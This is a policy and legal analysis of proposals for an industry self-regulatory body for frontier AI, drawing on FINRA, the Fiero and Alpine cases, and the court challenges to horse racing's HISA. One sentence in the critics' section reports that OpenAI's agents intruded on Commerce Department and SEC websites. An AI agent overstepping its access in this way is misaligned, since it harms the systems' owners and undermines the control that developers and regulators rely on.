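By November Amodei was asking for a statute. In his second essay, he outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the pace of development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily. Used this way, private rules could serve as a trial run, since Congress would find it easier to write a law around practices that developers had already tried. Gadinis says something similar happened in Europe, where the AI Act copied the companies' own systems of rules, review and monitoring almost intact. But the European Union also added fines, which the companies had never imposed on themselves.

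## The case against handing AI rules to the industry

Plans for an industry body have drawn opposition from people who agree on little else. Some want the government to write the rules. Smaller developers fear rules written by their largest competitors. Some lawyers and libertarians object to any private organization that can punish people under federal law, whether in AI or in another industry such as horse racing.

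### Public rules first

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …* (2026), Graham Steele, a Treasury official under President Biden, draws on the history of finance to ask who should decide when and how companies deploy their AI models. He warns that policymakers could lock in a system that serves a few established developers and their investors at the public's expense. Steele would still give an SRO a role, so long as it does not replace other regulation. In *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026), the Roosevelt Institute quotes him as saying that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework".

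The 2008 crisis gives this argument some support. From 2004 the SEC supervised the parent companies of the five largest independent investment banks under a programme they had joined voluntarily. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had turned to larger banks for rescue. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then closed the programme and blamed its voluntary design. But the SEC's inspector general found that SEC staff had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns and not acted on them, so public supervision can fail too.

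Elizabeth Wilkins, who runs the Roosevelt Institute, was harsher in *Fear Itself* (2026). Amodei had just called on developers to slow down together, and Altman and Musk had quickly endorsed the idea. Wilkins gave two reasons to be sceptical of the companies' safety claims. Talk of human extinction can crowd out nearer and more concrete harms, because attention is limited. Companies can also use safety as a "moat", since a frightening enough risk will justify rules that keep competitors out. Wilkins wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

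Others made similar complaints in September. Bill Gates said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticized it at a conference in Amsterdam, Stan reported. After the White House signing, Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the Joint Commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had intruded on websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC, two of the agencies that various plans would put in charge of an AI body. The intrusions are good evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but weaker evidence that those agencies would control them better.

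Thomas replies in Lawfare that these critics have voluntary self-regulation in mind, not an SRO with compulsory membership and a supervising agency. Thomas also cites polling in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slowed, and presents the SRO as a way to provide that regulation. That distinction between voluntary self-regulation and an SRO answers Görgen fairly well, because Görgen was attacking a set of promises. It answers Wilkins less well, since a body that tests for cyber and biological risks could work perfectly and still do nothing about lost jobs. Steele and Thomas may not be far apart, since both accept an SRO under public authority and differ mainly over how much regulation should exist outside it.

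AI companies had offered the G7 governments a shared framework for setting standards. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed that the governments accept, provided that they and civil society joined the process and could enforce the results.

### Rules that small developers cannot afford

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez objects to letting a few dominant companies write safety standards for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. Cohere, his company, sells systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure can harm many more people than the user. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has accused the AI giants of wanting "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like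 policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

Gomez's main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three firms official status. It never published criteria for other firms to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three official firms. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the three firms went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognized several more firms during those 25 years, which then disappeared in mergers, but the market did end up as concentrated as it began.

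The comparison fits SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors. If each developer hired its own auditor from a short approved list, an auditor who reported half-finished biological-risk tests would be accusing a paying customer. But the SEC's errors were fairly specific, and a statute could avoid them by requiring that the criteria for auditors be published and that auditors be paid from a common fund.

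The other precedent is the broad exemption from European competition law that car manufacturers won in 1985. They had argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who was qualified to sell and service them. AI developers could make the same argument about who is qualified to modify or host a model.

Even rules written in good faith can favour large companies, because many compliance costs are fixed. Testing a model for biological risks costs about as much when it has ten thousand users as when it has a hundred million. A secure facility and a legal team aren't much cheaper for a small company either. The figures below are invented to show the effect, and assume that both developers earn a profit of 10% of revenue before compliance.

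| Illustrative figures, per year | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Profit before compliance | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $15 million | $15 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.075% | 7.5% |
| Profit after compliance | $1.985 billion | $5 million |

The same bill takes less than 1% of the large developer's profit and three quarters of the small one's. The small developer could try to raise its prices by 7.5%, but its larger rival would need to raise its own by less than 0.1% and would probably take its customers. If the small developer instead paid the same share of its revenue as the large one, it would owe $150,000. An open-weight developer may also have little revenue from which to recover the cost, because anyone can run its model without paying it.

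Neither Meta nor Nvidia appears to have published an objection to an industry body, though their chief executives reportedly opposed the White House's draft order. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote a public letter in July supporting open-weight models. Cohere and many of the biggest AI companies signed it, though Anthropic did not, according to Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. A company can support open weights and still want a standards body, so the letter does not show whether Huang opposes one.

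The usual answer to Gomez is to exempt models below a compute threshold. Under Thomas's figure of 10²⁶ training operations, most small developers would owe nothing. But in the example, a developer whose next model just crossed the threshold would owe the whole $15 million, and might train a slightly smaller model to avoid it. Sharing the costs would help more. Nguyen and colleagues would have the industry pay for shared testing equipment, and Thomas would use public money to test open-weight models. Both ideas reduce what a small developer has to spend, but they don't give it a say in what the tests are, which is Gomez's main complaint.

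### Private officials with public powers

In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC cannot fine people through its own in-house tribunals and has to go before a jury. Russell Ryan argues in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (2026) that the same limit should apply to private regulators such as FINRA, horse racing's Authority and the board that oversees auditors. Ryan was a deputy chief of enforcement at FINRA for three years and is now a litigator at the New Civil Liberties Alliance. Ryan accepts that government agencies supervise the rules these bodies write, but argues that the agencies provide no meaningful supervision when the bodies investigate, prosecute and punish.

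If an AI body copied FINRA's procedure, its staff could demand documents and testimony from a developer suspected of releasing a half-tested model, without the approval of a court or the supervising agency. At FINRA, ignoring such a demand normally leads to a permanent bar from the industry. If the developer fought the charge, one of the body's employees and two volunteers from the industry would hear the case. FINRA can draw those volunteers from thousands of firms, but in an industry of a dozen developers, they would probably work for the defendant's rivals.

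Few members would get as far as a hearing. More than 90% of FINRA's enforcement actions end in a settlement, according to a review that Ryan cites. Congress has never set a maximum for FINRA's fines, so a member deciding whether to settle has to consider the risk of an open-ended penalty after a hearing without a jury.

Ryan objects to several of the features that attract Thomas. A private body can pay more than the government does, but Ryan points out that its leaders are also free from federal pay limits. Industry fees spare it the annual fight over appropriations, but Ryan compares them to a tax that Congress neither sets nor oversees. Such bodies are also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and most other federal transparency laws. Because an AI body would have to keep some test results secret anyway, outsiders would have few other ways to check its work, which makes Ryan's point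 about accountability harder to dismiss.

Kevin Frazier is more sympathetic to the idea. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Frazier adds two reasons to delegate to private experts. The science of AI safety needs investment on a scale ill-suited to existing government institutions, and other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the US government. Frazier calls this a "serious argument" but an incomplete one, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and its supporters may not fully acknowledge that history or the constitutional barriers.

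An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute traces the history of securities self-regulation. In the 1930s Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said that government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The exchanges' performance was disappointing, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change rules and to review penalties. The SEC also informally pressured the private bodies. They survived and kept much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decided what they could do.

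The Cato Institute expects the same to happen to an AI body, because courts require closer government supervision of a private body as it gains power to coerce. If the body could keep a model worth billions of dollars off the market, the developer would demand hearings and appeals, and would probably get them. These would cause the delays the body was meant to avoid. With looser supervision, the body might stay fast, but it would be more likely to lose in court.

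Cato would instead split the job among private bodies overseen by different agencies. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all evaluators. The private bodies could test, audit and recommend repairs. An agency would make any decision to fine a developer or block a release, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. The statute would set deadlines for that review and determine whether a developer could deploy its model during an appeal.

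Separating testing from punishment seems sensible. Separating testing by subject seems less so, because a frontier model can usually help with both hacking and biology, and its developer would therefore face at least two sets of examiners. If each set cost as much as the single body in the example above, the small developer would owe $30 million against a profit of $20 million. Cato says a model built for one purpose could skip the irrelevant standards, but this would help makers of specialized tools more than general developers. Cato also wants evaluators to compete, and admits that developers might then shop for a lenient one. The common minimum would limit this only if CAISI could tell when an evaluator had fallen below it.

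Supporters of an SRO can reply that they have already conceded much of this. Thomas's July design leaves suspensions and large fines to the agency, so a public official would impose the most serious penalties on the developer with the half-tested model. Joseph Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, recalls that the newspaper once called SROs an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and wanted to abolish them. Hoefer thinks one may suit AI anyway, but would insist on real government review. A private body can still be useful under close supervision. FINRA lost much of its independence and still does a lot of work that the SEC would otherwise have to do.

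### Where the critics disagree

Wilkins and Ryan both dislike private regulators, but a remedy that satisfied one might alarm the other. Wilkins wants more public power over AI companies. If Congress gave that power to an ordinary agency, Ryan's complaint about unaccountable private prosecutors would no longer apply. But under *Jarkesy* the agency would still have to seek many of its fines in court, so it might be slow to punish violations.

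Keeping the government out has the opposite effect. Most of Ryan's objections would not apply to SAFA, but Wilkins and Gomez would consider a body run by the largest developers alone close to the worst outcome. Gomez's argument doesn't clearly support government regulation either, because a public agency can also write expensive rules, and the small developer in the example would owe the same $15 million whoever wrote them.

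Cato and Steele might partly agree on penalties. Cato would let private experts examine models and leave coercion to the government, and Steele's "small part" for self-regulation could include this arrangement. It would not settle who writes the tests, because Gomez wants developers outside the largest companies to take part from the start.

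## How statute makes a securities body's rules binding

FINRA's power to demand documents, hold hearings and impose fines depends on the rule that a broker must be a member to trade with the public, a rule Congress took 45 years to adopt.

### From private club to compulsory membership

American brokers regulated themselves long before Congress regulated them. In 1791 a group of New York traders agreed on fourteen rules and refused to deal with anyone who broke them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024). Well into the twentieth century, courts treated stock exchanges as private clubs with wide freedom to expel their members. FINRA stresses this tradition in its *Brief in Opposition*, submitted to the Supreme Court in 2025 in response to a member that called FINRA unconstitutional.

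After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC and put the exchanges under it. But a lot of trading went through informal networks of dealers outside the exchanges, and the SEC was too small to police them. Congress chose not to enlarge it and instead passed the *Maloney Act* (1938), which let dealers form an association, register it with the SEC and discipline one another.

Membership was voluntary, but dealers had a strong commercial reason to join. An association could let its members give each other discounts while forbidding them to offer outside dealers better prices than the general public got. A dealer that stayed out would have to pay retail prices for securities its competitors bought wholesale. Rivals who agreed on such terms on their own would risk an antitrust suit, but Congress provided that the new law would prevail over any conflicting federal law then in force.

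The SEC registered the first association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), in 1939. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which is now the only registered association.

Congress made two large changes in between. In 1975 it required the SEC to approve most new rules before they took effect. In 1983 it ended dealers' option to stay out of NASD and have the SEC regulate them directly, and since then nearly every broker that deals with the public has had to join. The House committee's reasons included cost, because the SEC would have needed many more staff to supervise those dealers as closely as NASD supervised its members. This gives some support to Thomas's prediction that Congress would rather use an SRO than build up an agency, although Thomas puts more weight on expertise and speed than on saving money.

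### Control over entry

Section 15 of the Securities Exchange Act, titled *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* in the U.S. Code, binds brokers to the rules of a securities association, such as FINRA, by requiring most of them to be members. A broker must register with the SEC, and under section 15(b)(1) the registration does not take effect until the broker has joined an association. Section 15(b)(8) then makes it unlawful for a registered broker to trade most securities without belonging to one. Firms that trade only on an exchange of which they are members are exempt, and the SEC can exempt others. Any other firm that resigned from FINRA would have to give up most of its business.

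Because FINRA, a private body, controls who may enter the industry, Congress attached conditions in section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act. FINRA must admit any registered broker unless the broker lacks money or competence or has a record of serious misconduct. It cannot reject a firm for doing too little business, and the SEC can order it to admit a firm it wrongly rejected. Members must have fair representation in choosing the directors, and the board must include at least one person from outside the industry to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. FINRA's rules may not fix commissions or burden competition more than the purposes of the Act require.

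Similar conditions would address part of Aidan Gomez's complaint about large developers writing rules for small ones. A small AI company would have a right to join, a say in choosing the board and an agency to appeal to, though it might still be outvoted most of the time.

### The SEC's control over the rules

The SEC's powers over FINRA come mainly from section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. Under section 19(b), FINRA files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. Those proceedings can last until 240 days after publication. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act, even if it would have preferred a different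 one.

If the SEC misses its deadline to act on a proposed FINRA rule, the rule is deemed approved, which protects FINRA from SEC inaction. But if Congress copied this provision for AI, a testing rule could become binding without any official having judged it, because the supervising agency was short of staff. That is a real possibility if the agency is CAISI, since some of SAFA's planners reportedly doubt it has enough resources.

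The SEC can use section 19(c) to write a different rule into FINRA's rulebook. It must first publish the text and its reasons, and let people argue against the change in person. The new rule counts as FINRA's and not the SEC's, so FINRA has to enforce it even if FINRA opposed it.

The SEC's power was narrower in 1938. It could strike out an association's rule, but it could add one only on four subjects, all concerning the association's internal affairs, such as disciplinary procedure or the choice of officers. The SEC also had to ask the association to make the change and give it a reasonable time to act. Thomas's AI agency would work in much the same way, but its procedure would also cover safety rules, where members have the most to gain from delay.

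### The duty to enforce

An industry-run body may be tempted to write strict rules and not enforce them. Section 19(g) therefore requires FINRA to enforce its own rules and the federal securities laws unless it has a reasonable excuse. If it fails, section 19(h) allows the SEC to censure it, restrict its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. The SEC can also remove a FINRA officer or director who, without good reason, failed to enforce the rules, and it can expel a member from FINRA for serious violations of securities law.

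Revoking FINRA's registration is probably too drastic to use. Since FINRA is the only registered association, more than 3,000 firms would lose the membership they need to trade, and the SEC would have to exempt them or let the market close. Removing a director is a more believable threat. An AI law that recognized a single SRO would create the same problem, so the law's lesser penalties would need to be strong enough to matter.

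### One case from complaint to appeal

Alpine Securities, a broker whose finances worsened in 2018, raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. Customers complained, and FINRA's staff opened an investigation. FINRA also examines firms routinely, so a case can begin without a complaint. The staff cannot subpoena anyone, so they rely on the threat of barring members to get their records.

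In August 2019 the staff charged Alpine with breaking FINRA's rules. Alpine fought the charges, and in March 2022 a hearing panel found that Alpine had imposed unreasonable fees and seized customers' securities. The panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to compensate customers and stop charging the fees. FINRA penalizes at least several hundred firms and individuals in a typical year, and Ryan finds that only about two dozen of those penalties follow a contested decision.

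Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee of volunteers from inside and outside the industry. The appeal automatically suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop charging the fees. Alpine could have asked the SEC to review that order but did not. According to FINRA's staff, Alpine violated the order more than 35,000 times and collected over $4 million. The staff then started a second case under an expedited procedure, in which a firm has no right to an internal appeal and an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it.

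Alpine went to court, and in November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled provisionally, on constitutional grounds, that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court let the expedited case continue. In March 2025, more than five and a half years after the charges, the adjudicatory council decided the original appeal. It ordered the expulsion but postponed it so that Alpine could go to the SEC first.

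The SEC considers a case afresh. Under section 19(e), it can uphold, reduce or cancel a penalty, but not increase it. The member can then go to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

| Stage | Who decides | Is the penalty in force meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and charges | FINRA's staff | There is no penalty yet |
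| Hearing | One FINRA employee and two volunteers from the industry | There is no penalty yet |
| Internal appeal | National Adjudicatory Council or, very rarely, FINRA's board | No, except for a cease-and-desist order |
| SEC review | The SEC | Fines and suspensions: no. Expulsions and bars: yes, unless postponed |
| Court review | Federal appeals judges | Yes, unless the SEC or the court postpones it |

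FINRA's own rules delay fines and suspensions while the SEC reviews them. Section 19(d) alone would leave every penalty in force during the review unless the SEC ordered otherwise. The law Congress passed in 1938, by contrast, suspended every penalty as soon as a member appealed.

If an AI body adopted FINRA's rules and fined a developer for releasing a model with half its biological-risk tests unfinished, the developer would not have to pay until the SEC's counterpart had ruled. If the case took as long as Alpine's, newer models would have replaced the one in dispute by then. An order to stop offering the model would take effect much sooner and would probably worry the developer more than the fine.

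The Exchange Act is not much help with emergencies of this kind. Section 15A(h) lets FINRA suspend a member before a hearing, but only if another SRO has expelled or suspended it, or if it is in such financial or operating trouble that its customers are not safe. For AI, Congress would have to add a power to act against a dangerous model. After Alpine's case, Congress would be wise to add very fast agency review as well.

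### Fines that FINRA cannot collect

In December 2000 an NASD hearing panel expelled John Fiero's small New York brokerage firm, barred him from the industry and fined the two of them $1 million plus costs. They lost their internal appeal in 2002, did not appeal to the SEC, and did not pay. NASD sued them in a New York court for breach of contract, arguing that they had agreed to obey its rules when they registered. It won a judgment of $1.3 million, but New York's highest court overturned it in 2008 because only federal courts can enforce duties under the Exchange Act. Fiero and his firm filed their own federal suit the next day.

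Fiero and his firm lost at first, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for them in *John J. Fiero and Fiero Brothers, Inc. v. Finra* (2011), holding that FINRA has no authority to sue for its fines. Congress had described in detail when the SEC could go to court for penalties and had given self-regulatory organizations no such power. NASD, FINRA's predecessor, seemed not to have claimed the power before 1990, when it announced that it would start suing.

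The court also found that NASD had never properly adopted the rule in that announcement. NASD had filed it as a housekeeping change, which takes effect at once without public comment. The court considered it a substantive rule because it took away expelled members' freedom to stay out of the industry and not pay.

FINRA could therefore impose a fine that it could not collect. The judges thought this tolerable because FINRA could already impose a "draconian sanction", excluding a member that does not pay. That threat works on anyone who wants to stay in the business, but it could not work on Fiero, whom NASD had already barred.

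The SEC can fill part of the gap. It maintains that it can sue to enforce a penalty it has affirmed, and several appeals courts agree, though the Second Circuit left the point undecided. But the SEC can affirm a penalty only if the member appeals or the SEC reviews the case on its own initiative. An expelled member may therefore have a better chance of avoiding payment if it doesn't appeal than if it appeals and loses.

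Thomas originally wanted the AI SRO's fines to carry the force of federal law. After *Fiero*, a statute would have to say who can collect them. Ryan notes that Congress gave horse racing's Authority the power to bring its own cases in federal court. Thomas's later design avoids most of the problem because the agency imposes the substantial fines.

Thomas's plan to fast-track benchmark updates raises the other difficulty. If a new biological-risk benchmark required developers to run more tests, a developer could argue that it was actually a substantive rule, as the Fieros argued about NASD's collection policy. The statute should therefore list benchmarks among the changes that can take effect immediately, or let the agency add them to that list.

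*Fiero* is less of an obstacle to SAFA because the court relied on the Exchange Act's system of penalties and appeals, which would not govern an ordinary contract between AI companies.

### What only Congress can add

FINRA's main features compare with the plans for AI as follows.

| Feature of FINRA | Proposals for a supervised AI body | Could SAFA have it without Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| A company must belong in order to do business | Thomas: yes. Hassabis: passing the tests becomes compulsory later. Google: audits are voluntary | No |
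| An agency approves the rules and can rewrite them | Thomas: yes, within limits. Google and Hassabis: federal oversight, with less detail | Only if the members agreed to follow an agency's advice |
| An agency and then a federal court review penalties | Thomas: yes | No, but members could agree to arbitration |
| The body has a legal duty to enforce its rules | Thomas: yes, and the agency could punish neglect | Only a duty owed to the members |
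| The body can inspect members' records | Thomas and Google: audits | Yes, for companies that sign |
| The body can fine its members | Thomas: the agency imposes large fines | Yes, for companies that sign |

Compulsory membership would be the hardest feature to replace. The president could refuse to buy AI from companies outside the body, as Thomas has suggested, but a developer with enough private customers might accept that loss. A state could make membership a condition of doing business there, though the industry is asking Congress to override state laws on AI. Congress could also begin as it did in 1938, by letting members keep certain commercial advantages for themselves, perhaps including shared testing equipment. Without such a law, SAFA's founders would take a legal risk if they tried to disadvantage outsiders.

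Congress would also have to decide which activities to close to non-members. Securities trading is fairly easy to recognize, but an AI law could require membership for training a large model, using one or selling access to it. If the law covered only sales, a developer could keep using a partly tested model internally, which Thomas's audits are meant to prevent. If it covered training, some developers might train their models abroad.

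Expulsion may also be a less credible threat for AI developers than for brokers. When FINRA expels one of its 3,000 firms, the customers can go to another. If an AI body with a dozen members expelled one, it would cut off every business that had built its products on that company's models, perhaps including parts of the government. FINRA can also bar an individual from working for any member firm while the firm stays open. An AI law could let the body bar the executive who approved a release that broke the rules, or bar only the offending model from the market. Developers would have more reason to expect the body to use either power than to expel a company.

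## Whether a private body may write and enforce federal rules

Congress could pass a statute giving an AI body all of FINRA's powers, but the first developer to face a serious penalty would probably challenge the statute under the private nondelegation doctrine. The Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the president and the courts. Under the doctrine, officials may take advice and help from private people but may not hand that power to them. Judges have been trying to distinguish help from delegation since the coal cases of the 1930s.

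### From coal to stockbrokers

In 1935 Congress let part of the coal industry set terms for the rest. If the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half of the country's miners, the agreement bound everyone in the scheme. Producers and miners in each district could set minimum wages in much the same way. Producers owed a 15% tax on their coal, but those who joined the scheme got nine tenths of it back. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Justice George Sutherland called it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private businesses whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

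Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards made up mostly of coal producers proposed minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), a law review note, recounts that the justices accepted that regulating prices is a job for government but found that the boards only assisted the commission, under its "pervasive surveillance and authority". The producers on the boards were no less self-interested than those of 1935, but the commission now had the final decision on prices.

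Courts still apply the *Adkins* test, which allows a private body to use government power only if it "functions subordinately" to an agency that has authority over it and monitors its conduct.

Between 1952 and 1982 three federal appeals courts applied the same reasoning to stockbrokers, and upheld the powers of NASD, FINRA's predecessor, because the SEC controlled its rules. Judges now disagree about whether those rulings also cover an SRO's enforcement work. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three nearby states, held that they do. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, replied in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that none of the earlier courts had considered whether a private body may use executive power, the power to investigate and punish. He is right that the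 brokers didn't frame their arguments that way. But in *Todd & Co. v. SEC* (1977) the court also relied on the SEC's duty to make its own findings and choose its own penalty, so the older cases support the Sixth Circuit's reading more than he acknowledges.

### Horse racing and the power to write rules

Horse racing's regulator is the best guide to how courts would treat a new AI body. Congress passed HISA in 2020, modelling it on the securities statute, and opponents have been suing over it ever since. The Authority, a private non-profit corporation, writes national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety for thoroughbred racing. Five of its nine governors come from outside the industry. Owners, trainers, jockeys and others must register with it and obey its rules. The FTC publishes each rule the Authority proposes and then has 60 days to approve or reject it.

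At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it could not question the Authority's judgment. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this arrangement put a private body above a government agency and struck the Act down. The judges contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can rewrite FINRA's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC nearly the same power over the Authority's rules.

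Every appeals court that has considered the amended Act has upheld the power to write rules. They disagree about the power to enforce them.

| Ruling | Power to write rules | Power to enforce rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, November 2022 | Struck down | Not decided |
| Sixth Circuit, March 2023 | Upheld after Congress's repair | Upheld |
| Fifth Circuit, July 2024 | Upheld | Struck down |
| Eighth Circuit, September 2024 | Upheld | Upheld, with one judge dissenting |
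| Sixth Circuit, December 2025 | Upheld | Upheld |
| Fifth Circuit, June 2026 | Upheld | Struck down |

The horsemen who brought the Fifth Circuit case argued that Congress's amendment had changed little, because the Authority still wrote the first draft and the FTC still had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. Duncan answered that the problem had been the FTC's inability to overrule the Authority, and that nobody had ever objected to a private body proposing rules. The horsemen also pointed out that the FTC might need months to change a rule it had approved. Duncan thought the FTC could postpone the rule's effective date, and that a court could deal with any real gap when one arose.

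### Whether later review of a penalty is enough

The Authority can also investigate people, subpoena their records, search their premises, fine them and ask a court for an injunction against them. Another private organization handles doping cases on its behalf. Anyone it penalizes can ask an FTC judge, and then the commissioners, to consider the case afresh. In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that this supervision was inadequate. Duncan reissued that opinion in June 2026 with some additions.

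Duncan's main objection is that the FTC steps in too late. By the time it can review a fine, the Authority has already investigated, searched, charged and judged the person. The penalty also takes effect immediately unless an official chooses to postpone it.

Many cases never reach an FTC decision. In one that Duncan describes, a woman alleged that the Authority's investigators had interrogated her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years, and she settled while her appeal was pending. Duncan compares the Authority to car enthusiasts allowed by a city to pull over speeding drivers and write tickets. The enthusiasts are enforcing the law even if the mayor can cancel a fine later. When the Authority sues for an injunction, the FTC has no role before or after the suit.

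The Sixth Circuit had already reasoned in 2023 that the FTC could use its new power over the Authority's rules to control enforcement as well. For example, it could ban overbroad subpoenas, give suspects a full hearing and a free lawyer, or perhaps even require the Authority to get permission before suing anyone. Duncan thinks this would amount to rewriting the statute. Congress gave the powers to investigate and sue to the Authority by name, and he does not think an agency can take them away by adopting a rule.

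The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth in September 2024. The horsemen who lost there asked the Supreme Court to review the decision through Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024). The foundation, which represents them free of charge, objects to "unaccountable private actors" holding such power and warns that the penalties could force people of modest means out of the sport. The Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold on 28 October 2024 in *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc. v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective* (2024) while it considered whether to take the case, with Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissenting.

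### Consumers' Research and the second round

On 27 June 2025 the justices ruled six to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, but they did not decide the racing cases. *Consumers' Research* concerned a fund, paid for by telephone companies, that subsidizes telecommunications for poor customers, rural hospitals, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company projects how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set each telephone company's share. The Court held that an agency "may enlist private parties to give it recommendations" as long as it keeps the power to decide.

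The company was clearly subordinate to the FCC, which appointed its board, approved its budget, made the rules it worked under and could review its actions afresh. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". Its projections had no effect until the FCC accepted them. Three days later the Court set aside three appeals courts' rulings on HISA and told all three courts to reconsider.

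In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit reached the same result as before, holding in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* that the FTC has "the final say over the Act's key rulemaking and enforcement provisions". The court relied on the FTC's power to make rules for the Authority's investigations and to review penalties afresh. But the case was a facial challenge, which succeeds only if a law is invalid in every situation. The court left open how it would treat a complaint about a particular investigation.

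In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit also reached the same result as before. Duncan wrote that *Consumers' Research* had restated the test his court was already using. Nobody had to obey the telephone fund's administrator until the FCC acted, whereas the Authority's investigators can search a barn without asking the FTC. He also compared the FTC with the SEC, which can investigate and sue brokers itself, withdraw FINRA's recognition and remove its directors. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. Duncan declined to say whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.

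The Trump administration defends HISA in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), filed in August. Government lawyers give the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often with a riding crop. The Authority finds a violation by watching a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. In that case, the lawyers argue, the Authority has only made a recommendation. Since one valid use is enough to defeat a facial challenge, they think the Act should stand.

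The brief adds that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. In December 2025 the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to get the agency's permission before doing either. By Duncan's reasoning, the FTC had no power to make that change.

The government has the better argument about facial challenges. The riding-crop case seems unobjectionable if the penalty takes effect only after the FTC has watched the video. But HISA penalties are not automatically delayed until the FTC reviews them, which weakens the comparison with the telephone fund, whose administrator could not affect anyone before the FCC acted. Duncan's position is also stronger on searches, because later review cannot undo a search.

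In a separate case, the racetrack company Churchill Downs sued the Authority in a federal trial court in Kentucky over a bill of roughly $2 million. The Authority had based its fees partly on the size of each track's prizes. In April 2026 the court held that this formula was arbitrary and capricious, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The judge applied the standard that courts use for federal agencies, and questioned the Sixth Circuit's reasoning about HISA while accepting that it was binding. The Authority has since switched to a fee for each horse that starts a race. Google or another large seller of compute could bring the same kind of suit over Thomas's levy, so the body would need good reasons for its formula even if Congress had capped the total.

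### The petitions at the Supreme Court

Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana, which lost in the Sixth Circuit, went back to the Supreme Court on 15 May (Supreme Court, *No. 25-1325*, 2026). Their petition challenges both the rulemaking and the enforcement powers (Office of the Oklahoma Attorney General, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The states call their case "an ideal vehicle" for settling the question, according to the racing press (Thornton, *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go*, 2026).

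On 10 and 14 August, the Authority and the government petitioned the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The Department of Justice wants the Court to hear those two petitions and hold the states' petition in the meantime. It argues that the appeals courts disagree only about enforcement, and that only the Fifth Circuit has struck down the enforcement provisions. All three petitions were still pending on 28 August. In June, the law firm Jones Walker thought the Court would probably agree to hear the dispute. As of July, the Eighth Circuit had not issued its second ruling.

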